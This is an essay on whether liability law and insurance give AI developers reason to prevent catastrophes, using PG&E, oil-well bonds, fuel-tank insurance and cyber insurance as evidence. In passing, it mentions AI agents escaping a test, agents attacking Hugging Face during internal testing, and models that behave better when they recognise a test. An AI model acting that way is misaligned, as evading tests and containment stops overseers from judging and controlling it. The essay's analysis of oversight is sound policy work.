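Anthropic was worth about $1.75tn at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A company worth that much could in principle sell new shares to pay a $1tn judgment, but the money would be hardest to raise when victims needed it. Its shares are valuable because investors expect large profits, and they would expect much less from a company whose model had just done $1tn of damage.

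Shareholders would lose money in that collapse whether or not any victim was compensated, so they have their own reason to want safety. If the disaster in the example wiped out a company worth $1.75tn, halving the chance of it would be worth $875m a year to shareholders, and managers acting for them would pay $400m for the precaution. Trout makes a related criticism, that the standard model counts a firm's current assets but ignores its future profits. The $150bn example therefore understates the incentive that the most valuable developers have to prevent a $1tn loss.

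If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $16tn loss, halving that chance would prevent $8bn of expected harm a year. It would save shareholders only $875m a year in expected losses, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. They would therefore reject a precaution that cost $1bn a year, even though it would prevent eight times that much harm. The incentive is weakest for a developer that is losing the race, because its shares are worth less, and that developer is also the most tempted to cut corners.

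### What victims could reach

Victims may not be able to reach even the money that a developer and its owners have. A company's debts are its own, so shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the rest. Anthropic's seven founders hold shares worth nearly $150bn at the listing price, according to The Korea Times, and each planned to sell about $250m of them in the listing, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reported. If Anthropic later owed more than it had, their remaining shares might become worthless, but its creditors generally couldn't touch the money from the earlier sales. (A founder who was personally negligent could still be sued for that.)

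Limited liability also protects parent companies, because they are shareholders. If SpaceX keeps xAI in a separate subsidiary, a victim of xAI's models can reach the subsidiary's assets but usually not SpaceX's other assets. Courts will "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay if it has abused the arrangement, for example by treating the subsidiary's money as its own. They can also hold the parent liable for its own conduct. Shavell lists wider liability for parents among his remedies, because a parent with its own assets at risk has a reason to control what its subsidiary does.

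Some companies have tried to shift their liability to a separate company after the harm was done. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Courts rejected that attempt and two later ones, but the claimants waited years.

A lender that takes a data center as security is also repaid from it before tort victims, who share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. Suppose the developer with $150bn borrows $60bn against its data centers and pays the money to its shareholders. It now has only $90bn to lose, so the $400m precaution saves it $45m a year instead of $75m. The lenders have little reason to object if their collateral would survive the disaster.

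Leasing has a similar effect, because a company's creditors can't seize equipment that belongs to someone else. Under a $63bn deal announced in October 2026, a new company financed by banks and investors will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Anthropic's suppliers could also become rival creditors. The company has committed to spend $895.4bn on computing, with $69.8bn due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About $213.8bn of this is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), so about $682bn is more firmly committed. These payments are for future services, so they aren't debts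 like a bank loan. But if Anthropic went bankrupt and stopped buying, the suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, less whatever they earned by renting the capacity to someone else.

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company and gathers the claims in one court. Unsecured creditors then generally share what remains in proportion to what they are owed. If a developer had $150bn left, victims were owed $1tn and suppliers proved another $250bn in damages, each creditor would get 12 cents on the dollar, and victims would receive $120bn in total.

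### How PG&E paid for its fires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, is a real example of a company facing claims larger than its net assets. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of its transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E was already facing claims over fires from the year before. Its last accounts before the Camp Fire showed assets of about $71bn and liabilities of about $52bn, which left roughly $20bn to meet wildfire claims that PG&E estimated at more than $30bn. It had about $1.4bn of insurance for the Camp Fire, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

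PG&E settled the wildfire claims for $25.5bn. Insurers that had paid their customers for burned homes, and investors who had bought some of those insurers' claims, got $11bn. Local governments got $1bn. The remaining $13.5bn went to a trust for individual victims, but half of it was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. By 2024, the trust was paying about 70% of each approved claim. PG&E's bondholders kept most of what they were owed, and its old shareholders kept part of the company.

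PG&E had good legal reason to expect a large bill, because California courts hold electricity companies liable for property damage that their equipment causes, even if they weren't negligent. The company still didn't repair a century-old line in time. It's hard to say how much of the neglect came from PG&E's limited assets, because its shareholders also had a lot to lose. The shares fell by more than 80% between the autumn of 2017 and the bankruptcy. If managers neglected the line because they underestimated the danger, they would have done the same even if the company had ten times the assets.

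Shavell suggests criminal penalties for injurers who can't pay, since the threat of prison may deter people who have no more money to lose. But a company can't go to prison. When PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, its fine was about $3.5m, and prosecutors charged no individual executive.

Victims of an AI disaster could receive less compensation than the victims of PG&E's fires did. After the fires, PG&E still had its power lines and millions of customers who couldn't buy electricity elsewhere, so it could borrow against their future bills to pay for the settlement. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival within days. Its engineers can also leave for competitors because, as Trout notes, California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. If regulators then banned the model that had caused the harm, the developer's most valuable asset would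 be worth nothing to its creditors.

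## Evidence on whether liability prevents rare disasters

PG&E's history can't show how much of its neglect came from its limited assets. Researchers can learn more by comparing many firms before and after a change in what they have to pay. Much of the best evidence is about polluters, because regulators keep records of thousands of leaks and spills.

### Firms that can walk away

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a June 2001 Texas law that made every oil and gas producer post a bond, a guarantee that the state can draw on if the producer doesn't clean up. About 80% of producers had revenue below $1.05m a year, so a serious accident could easily cost more than they owned. Insurers based the price of cover on a producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

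In a normal year, about 10% of producers left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* estimates that the bond requirement raised that share by five to seven percentage points in the year it took effect, mostly among the smallest firms. Firms that left abandoned fewer wells without plugging them, about three a month across the state compared with 16 before. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, with a drop among small producers and hardly any change among large ones, as the theory of limited assets predicts.

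Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. They are the closest thing in the study to a disaster, but the evidence on them is also the weakest. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to producers, so he had only statewide totals and couldn't show that small firms caused the fall. When he used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%. Another change specific to Texas could explain part of that fall, although the state regulator's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

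The bonds had these effects even though they were small. A producer with 100 or more wells has to post $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. If the owner goes bankrupt or disappears, the public can still end up paying most of the bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had nearly 8,900 such wells.

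Larger companies can also sell a well before the cleanup is due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Wells that change hands keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may simply move a well to a firm that can run it more cheaply, as the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026) acknowledges.

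A large company can get similar protection by keeping dangerous work in a subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent itself ran the site. Federal courts in some regions already followed a similarly narrow rule. Courts elsewhere had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have, so the ruling reduced parents' liability in those regions.

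In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two sets of regions, controlling for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. In the five years after their parents gained protection, plants put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants did. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output and employment barely changed. They seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, and the increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay for a cleanup.

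The study covers nearly 7,000 parent companies, but it measures routine disposal, such as dumping waste in landfills, using amounts the plants report themselves. Plant managers decide every week how much waste to put in a landfill, whereas explosions are accidents, so the percentages are little evidence of how parent liability affects the risk of explosions.

A company can go further and leave dangerous work to an independent small firm. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argued that companies have more reason to do this when the work causes diseases that develop slowly, because workers may fall ill decades after exposure, when the small firm no longer exists. It linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into hazardous industries. But small firms can enter an industry for other reasons, such as liability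 raising their larger rivals' costs and prices. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown in response to state liability laws.

### Strict liability and insurance priced by risk

Alberini and Austin (1999) mainly examined whether strict liability reduces toxic spills, by comparing accidental releases across US states from 1987 to 1995. Many states have their own versions of the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, and some of these versions make polluters strictly liable.

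In the 2001 version, strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but only when the model allowed for spills influencing a state's choice of law. States with many spills have more reason to adopt strict liability, so simply comparing states with and without it can make the law look ineffective. The result therefore depends on how well the economists modeled legislatures' behavior. Alberini and Austin (2002) also found that smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, so the law seems to have worked less well on firms with fewer assets to lose.

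*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) has a clearer comparison. Federal rules require owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to have at least $1m of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. These funds typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and drivers paid for the rest through a fuel tax.

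By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. One insurer's annual prices ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The table shows what happened at sites that operated throughout the study.

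| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance, priced by risk | 8.08 | 3.51 | −57% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 6.27 | 3.72 | −41% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 6.04 | 3.84 | −36% |

Yin and colleagues estimate that, including sites that closed, Michigan's leak rate fell by over 20% more than its neighbors' rates did. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in cleanup costs. At least half of the extra drop came from the closure of sites that were especially likely to leak.

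Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. It may also have gained more than its neighbors from a 1998 federal deadline for protecting old tanks against corrosion. Private insurance gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, because premiums rose after a claim. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did so, since the fine was $11,000 a day and states required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, but they couldn't rule it out. The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show what effect liability would have had without insurance.

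The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 provides better evidence about large accidents. Congress passed it after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The act made shipowners strictly liable for cleanup costs and damages, usually up to a limit, and required them to show that they could pay. Large tanker spills in US waters then became much rarer.

But the same act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the oil spilled in a tanker accident by 62%. Large spills also became rarer outside the US, where the act didn't apply but international rules also came to require double hulls. Liability may have helped, but the drop in US spills can't show how much.

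### Injured patients and customers

Doctors face far more lawsuits than tanker owners, so there is more evidence on medical malpractice, but it is mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s and found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose compared with other states. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the US military, whose active-duty members can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Hospitals seemed to spend about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the care that liability encourages may therefore do more to protect doctors from lawsuits than to help patients.

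In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products. Customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set safety standards, so manufacturers already have reasons to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell found little statistical evidence that lawsuits had made such products safer. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that this evidence was nowhere near enough to justify ending liability, and that lawsuits also let injured people hold a manufacturer to account.

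One direct test came in 1994, when Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that a plane became less likely to crash once it passed that age, apparently because its owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

None of this is much of an argument against making AI developers liable to strangers. A pilot can inspect a plane or stay on the ground in bad weather, but someone who catches an engineered virus had no such choice. Polinsky and Shavell's argument also relies on pressure from customers, so it applies better to harm suffered by users of a popular chatbot, if they can tell which chatbots are dangerous and regulators set real standards.

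### What liability does to innovation

Liability could lead developers to invent safer systems or to give up useful ones. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found both effects in medicine. In 2017, the two economists reported that inventors patented fewer medical devices when US states limited the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals. The drop was largest in the fields where doctors faced the most claims. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to want better equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it.

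Their 2022 paper on medical implants found the opposite. A small company that made jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990 after many of the implants failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from the material, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, as did other suppliers. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers kept inventing new plastics at about the same rate.

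An AI developer could end up in DuPont's position. If a small company builds a medical chatbot on its model and then fails, injured patients will look for a richer defendant. The developer may decide that a few thousand dollars in fees isn't worth the risk and refuse to serve medical companies. Patients would lose any benefit from those chatbots, and the model would be no safer.

### Why the data stop short of catastrophe

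All these studies depend on events that happen often enough to count. Suppose a new liability rule halves a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, from 0.1% a year to 0.05%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances under the old and new rules, the number of firm-years they need under each rule is roughly

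n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

which comes to about 47,000. With five developers under each rule, the study would take more than 9,000 years and include about 70 catastrophes.

Liability's effect on small accidents may not indicate its effect on catastrophes, because the two can have different causes. Precautions against slips and falls, for example, do not stop a tank from overflowing with flammable liquid. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were keeping the risk of explosions under control.

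In 2010, executives visited the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that caused lost work time. That evening, a blowout killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP was one of the world's richest companies and was clearly liable, and the spill cost it more than $60bn. The prospect of such costs did not prevent this accident, though it may have prevented others that no record would show.

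A liability law could look successful while making people less safe. Suppose small accidents cost an industry $100m a year and the expected cost of catastrophes is $1bn a year. To avoid lawsuits, companies move safety staff from catastrophic risks to everyday ones. If small accidents then fall by 20% and the chance of a catastrophe rises by 5%, recorded losses will fall by $20m a year, but the expected cost of catastrophes will rise by $50m, a net increase in expected harm of $30m a year.

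Studies of ordinary accidents may also overstate how well managers respond to rare ones. A gas station owner sees the cost of an old tank in every year's premium, but a developer may never see a sign of a 0.1% risk. In a 1993 experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey let people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing money. Many bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Managers may ignore small chances in the same way. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among AI developers because the industry is young and includes many venture-backed startups.

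Other managers understand the danger and accept it. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) examined internal documents from DuPont, which had released a toxic chemical from a plant in West Virginia for decades. They concluded that DuPont knew about the risk and that polluting was a rational choice, given how unlikely the company was to be caught and how long any lawsuit would take. A greater chance of having to pay might have deterred DuPont, but better information wouldn't have.

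### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The studies of polluters are good evidence that firms take less care when they can escape the cost of harm. That is probably true of AI developers too, but the size of the effect in Texas can't be applied to them directly. A frontier developer with more than $100bn can pay for most accidents, so a modest bond would have little effect on it. A startup that adapts an open-weight model and has almost no assets is more comparable to the Texas firms. Akey and Appel's results are relevant to any developer with a richer parent company, such as xAI, which SpaceX owns.

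Michigan's insurers had advantages that AI insurers lack. They knew that old steel tanks leak, they could check a tank's age and material on a form, and they had thousands of past leaks to learn from. An owner could also buy a safer tank. Nobody has a comparable list of features that predict whether a model will cause a catastrophe, and a developer can't buy a model that experts know to be safe.

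Much of the improvement in Michigan and Texas came from the riskiest operators closing. In Texas, larger firms with better safety records took over most of the lost production. A large AI developer may be more careful than a small one, but it also trains more capable models. Driving out small developers could therefore reduce ordinary accidents but do little to reduce the largest risks.

Trout's conclusions about AI come from economic theory and other industries, so they don't measure how developers respond to lawsuits. The chatbot suits show how hard that would be to measure. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, and in November Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably played a part, but in those same months the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion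 chatbots, senators held a hearing on them, and California passed a law to regulate them. The companies were also responding to deaths that had already happened, whereas a developer would have to prevent a catastrophe before anyone could sue over it.

Researchers will find it hard to test the EU's new product-liability directive the way Boomhower tested the Texas rule, by comparing Texas with Louisiana, where producers faced no new rule. AI developers usually sell the same models in Europe and elsewhere, so if the directive makes those models safer, it will make them safer everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

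## Whether insurers make the firms they insure safer

Michigan's private insurers reduced leaks by charging more to insure the fuel tanks most likely to leak. Insurers can also influence customers through what they require before selling a policy, what they check while it runs and which claims they pay.

### How an insurer controls risk

An insurer can require safeguards before accepting a customer. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, which makes staff prove their identity with something besides a password. The insurer then sets a premium based on what it has learned about the customer. It usually also sets a deductible, the amount of any loss that the customer must pay before the insurer pays anything.

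While the policy runs, the insurer can inspect the customer's premises or monitor its behavior. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring, and those who accepted it then became 30% safer. After an accident, the insurer investigates and can refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms. Insurers also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws, as US car insurers did for airbags.

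Insurers make firms safer only if their safety measures outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. If insurance makes a firm careless enough to have 15% more accidents, and the insurer's inspections then prevent 10% of its accidents, the firm still has more accidents than it would without insurance.

Inspections also cost money. In the earlier example, a firm could spend $6m to cut the chance of a $200m harm from 10% to 5%. With full cover at a fixed price, it has no reason to do so. A $20m deductible wouldn't change that, because the precaution would save the firm only $1m in expected deductible payments. But if a $1m inspection lets an insurer offering full cover confirm that the firm has taken the precaution, the insurer's expected payout falls by $10m. That leaves $3m for the two to share after paying for the precaution and the inspection.

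On a policy that pays at most $2m, the same precaution would save the insurer only $100,000, so the inspection wouldn't be worth its cost. People in the industry told Trout that insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100m.

### Where insurers have a good record

Fire insurers backed a laboratory in 1894 to test electrical equipment, then a new and poorly understood cause of fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products. Weil argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who had to pay when it made a mistake. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a reliable mark. Buyers of an AI model have less reason to care whether it might harm strangers.

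Insurers also built the inspection system for steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Boilers suited this approach because an engineer could find a corroded plate and tell the owner to replace it, and what he learned from one boiler was useful for the next.

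The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, does similar work by crash-testing cars. No driver would pay for a series of crash tests, but insurers benefit when millions of customers buy safer cars. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says such work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Seat-belt laws, better roads and emergency medicine also contributed, so the figure doesn't measure what insurers achieved.

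American Nuclear Insurers comes closest to what optimists about AI insurance have in mind. It covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects power plants. The inspection results determine a plant's "Engineering Rating Factor", which raises or lowers its premium. Serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But federal inspectors also work at these plants, and operators began reviewing each other's safety after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to say how much insurers contributed.

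Trout's other example is workplace injuries. In the 1910s, US states began making employers pay for these injuries whether or not the employer had been negligent. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery was also improving in those years, which may explain part of the decline. But insurers had to pay for nearly every injury and had little to gain from arguing about fault, so they could save money mainly by preventing injuries.

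### Why critics expect less

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the damage done by moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages. When an insurer inspects a factory, it is usually trying to undo this carelessness, and it faces serious obstacles to making the factory safer than it would have been without insurance. One obstacle is competition, since an insurer that teaches a customer to prevent fires may lose that customer to a rival that didn't pay for the teaching and can charge less. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses.

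Several studies support critics who doubt that insurers make the firms they insure safer. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that when more US drivers had insurance, more people died on the roads. Shauhin Talesh (2015) examined insurance against discrimination claims by employees and found that insurers mainly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. This problem is general to liability insurance because insurers pay for successful claims rather than for harm, so they will prefer a good legal defense to a safer workplace when the defense costs less.

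Schwarcz later studied cyber insurance with Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they recount that the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the insurance did little to make computer systems more secure.

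Part of the problem was that insurers lacked data. Starting with California in 2002, states required companies to report thefts of personal information, but companies could usually keep ransomware attacks or espionage secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict new ones well. An unexpected rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

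Insurers also relied on long questionnaires instead of testing customers' systems. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical assessment might have found those accounts, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers didn't require one because they feared losing customers to rivals that asked for less.

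Because insurers couldn't tell which companies were secure, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security would usually pay the same premium, so it had little reason to spend the money except to avoid losses the policy didn't cover.

The response to a breach could be worse. Insurers often supplied a lawyer to oversee the investigation. A written account of the failure might help victims prove negligence, so some lawyers didn't want investigators to record or share their findings. Trout accepts this criticism and adds that lawyers sometimes stopped outside investigators from telling the hacked company what they had found. The company then couldn't learn from the breach, and the insurer didn't find out which safeguards had failed. An insurer covering an AI developer would have the same reason to keep quiet about how the developer's agents had escaped from a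 test.

Trout thinks cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and generally agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Riedenstein also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Regulators and software companies were promoting it too. Its wider use doesn't show how many attacks it stopped, but suggests that insurers can spread a safeguard once experts agree that it works. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

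### Trout's framework

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. His first condition for success is that the firm misjudges the cost of its accidents or doesn't bear all of it. If neither is true, an insurer has nothing to correct and can only make the firm more careless. An insurer may also help if firms neglect research that would benefit their rivals. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt strangers, where these problems are usually worst.

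He finds all these problems among frontier developers. He also suspects a "winner's curse", in which the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer that covers several developers has no stake in which one wins, and may judge the risk more soberly. But an accurate premium wouldn't slow the race by itself. If a developer already expected to pay $50m in damages for releasing a model early, replacing that with a $50m premium wouldn't change its decision. To slow the race, the insurer would have to set a minimum standard and refuse to cover developers that didn't meet it.

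According to Trout, whether insurers would have the means and the incentive to correct these problems depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

| Factor | When insurers do most to reduce harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large firms that can supply detailed information | Favorable, because there are only a few developers and they hold most of the expertise |
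| Risk | Potential losses are large, the law is clear and the danger changes slowly | Mixed, because losses could be very large but the law is unsettled and the technology changes quickly |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own) | Unfavorable unless developers or governments create a specialist |
| Insurance market | One insurer covers most of the industry, so rivals can't copy its safety work | Unfavorable if many insurers compete to sell small policies |

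Having a single insurer for the whole industry has a drawback under negligence law. Courts often judge a firm by its industry's usual practice, so the insurer can reduce its payouts by keeping that practice undemanding. It would make careless developers catch up with the others but might resist research showing that all of them should do more. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer followed usual practice.

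Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI considerably safer but probably won't unless governments intervene. He wants a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few leading developers against catastrophes, and he expects lawmakers would have to require this insurance.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit if more companies bought AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and AIUC didn't pay for it. AIUC's founders hold similar views. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurance could do for AI what it did for fire safety in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia.

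### What a crude price can do

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums by a firm's size and industry, as cyber insurers did. Trout replies that even a crude premium rises with a developer's activity, so it can discourage excessive activity even if it doesn't reward care. Cyber insurance shows that premiums set this way can at least keep insurers solvent. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya cyberattack, US cyber insurers' claims came to only about 32% of their premiums.

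Suppose AI agents cause an average of $10 of harm each per year, and insurers charge developers $10 a year for every agent in use, however safe it is. A developer that earns $6 a year from each agent will withdraw its agents. That is the right result if each agent causes $10 of harm. But if the developer has reduced the harm to $2, society loses a useful product, and the developer has no reason to reduce the harm further because its premium would not fall. A flat premium could therefore slow the industry down while driving out some of its safer products.

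The premium also has to depend on the activity that creates the danger. A premium based on revenue or the number of customers wouldn't rise when a developer tested a more dangerous model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Weil suggests also basing the premium on a model's training compute and safety evaluation results, and having the insurer reassess the developer before a major new training run. The premium would then reflect more of the risk, but only if the developer told the insurer about its unreleased models.

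Trout also points out that insurers don't need accurate prices to demand safeguards. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI agent that lacks protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The insurer would only need to know that the protection works well enough to be worth requiring.

### How insurers examine AI systems

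AI insurers have little claims data, but they can test a system before covering it. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which in effect audit the technology. If a customer-service agent makes 40 errors in 10,000 simulated tasks, and each error costs $500, the expected loss is $2 a task. At a million tasks a year, the insurer would expect to pay about $2m in claims. A developer that halved the error rate could reasonably ask for a premium $1m lower.

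Simulations reveal much less about rare disasters. If a disaster happens with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing none in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that would cause a disaster in 0.03% of tasks, or 300 in a million, has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without causing one. Danger may also come from situations that nobody thought to simulate, or from a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

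Insurers can also rely on audits. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers areas including security, privacy and reliability, and outside auditors check companies against it. A company that passes can show the result to insurers and wary customers. But if auditors only confirm that a safeguard exists, they will repeat the mistake of the cyber questionnaires.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend regular red teaming and continued monitoring after the insurer sells the policy. They note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so a test or a record of past claims soon goes out of date. They also want insurers to share data on incidents and ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, the opposite of what some cyber insurers' lawyers did. They cite as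 a precedent the Closed Claims Project, in which American anesthesiologists studied old malpractice files and found safer practices that helped reduce deaths.

These recommendations are mainly about companies that build or use agents. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model, because one failure could affect many customers at once. This exclusion may be prudent, but an insurer that won't pay for a frontier developer's mistakes has little reason to investigate them.

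Weil would have insurers cover developers directly, and would let them hire independent evaluators who answer to the insurer. Even then, he doubts that extreme catastrophes would affect premiums much, because the insurer could not pay for them either. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight for risks that premiums don't reflect.

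### Whether executives could lose their cover

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested another way for insurers to influence developers. Executives usually have directors-and-officers insurance, which pays their legal costs and damages when shareholders or others sue them personally. Sacks said that if employees reported a safety problem under the voluntary agreement AI companies have made on internal controls, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny executives this cover.

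That could be a strong incentive, because executives can't rely on the company's limited liability when someone sues them for their own conduct. But most of these policies cover bad decisions. They typically exclude deliberate fraud, and often only after a court has established it. An insurer would have a better case for refusing to pay if executives had concealed the problem when they applied for the policy. Many of these policies also exclude claims for injury and property damage, so the threat would matter mainly in suits by shareholders who had lost money after a disaster.

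The threat could also discourage executives from asking for written safety reports, much as the fear of lawsuits kept cyber investigators from writing down what they found. These insurers also have a poor record as supervisors. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that the insurers often did little that could meaningfully reduce corporate wrongdoing.

### Whether any developer has changed its conduct

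There is no good public evidence yet that an insurer's conditions have changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases its models. Hindustan Times quotes brokers and insurers who say insurance could impose guardrails on developers, but it gives no example of a developer that has changed its conduct as a result. A company that passes an audit may have improved its systems to do so, or it may have met the standard already. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the company was doing before it applied for cover.

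Insurers currently have little power over the largest developers. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about six and a half hours, so it could easily do without such a policy. A startup whose customers require proof of insurance has much more reason to accept an insurer's conditions.

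Insurers might have more influence on large developers through those developers' customers. Fire insurers affected what makers of electrical equipment produced without insuring them, because they insured the buildings where the equipment was installed. Similarly, if insurers covered only businesses using models that had passed a demanding test, developers would have to pass it or lose sales. But insurers would want such a test only if they had to pay when the underlying model failed.

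## AI cover and AI exclusions on the market, 2023 to 2026

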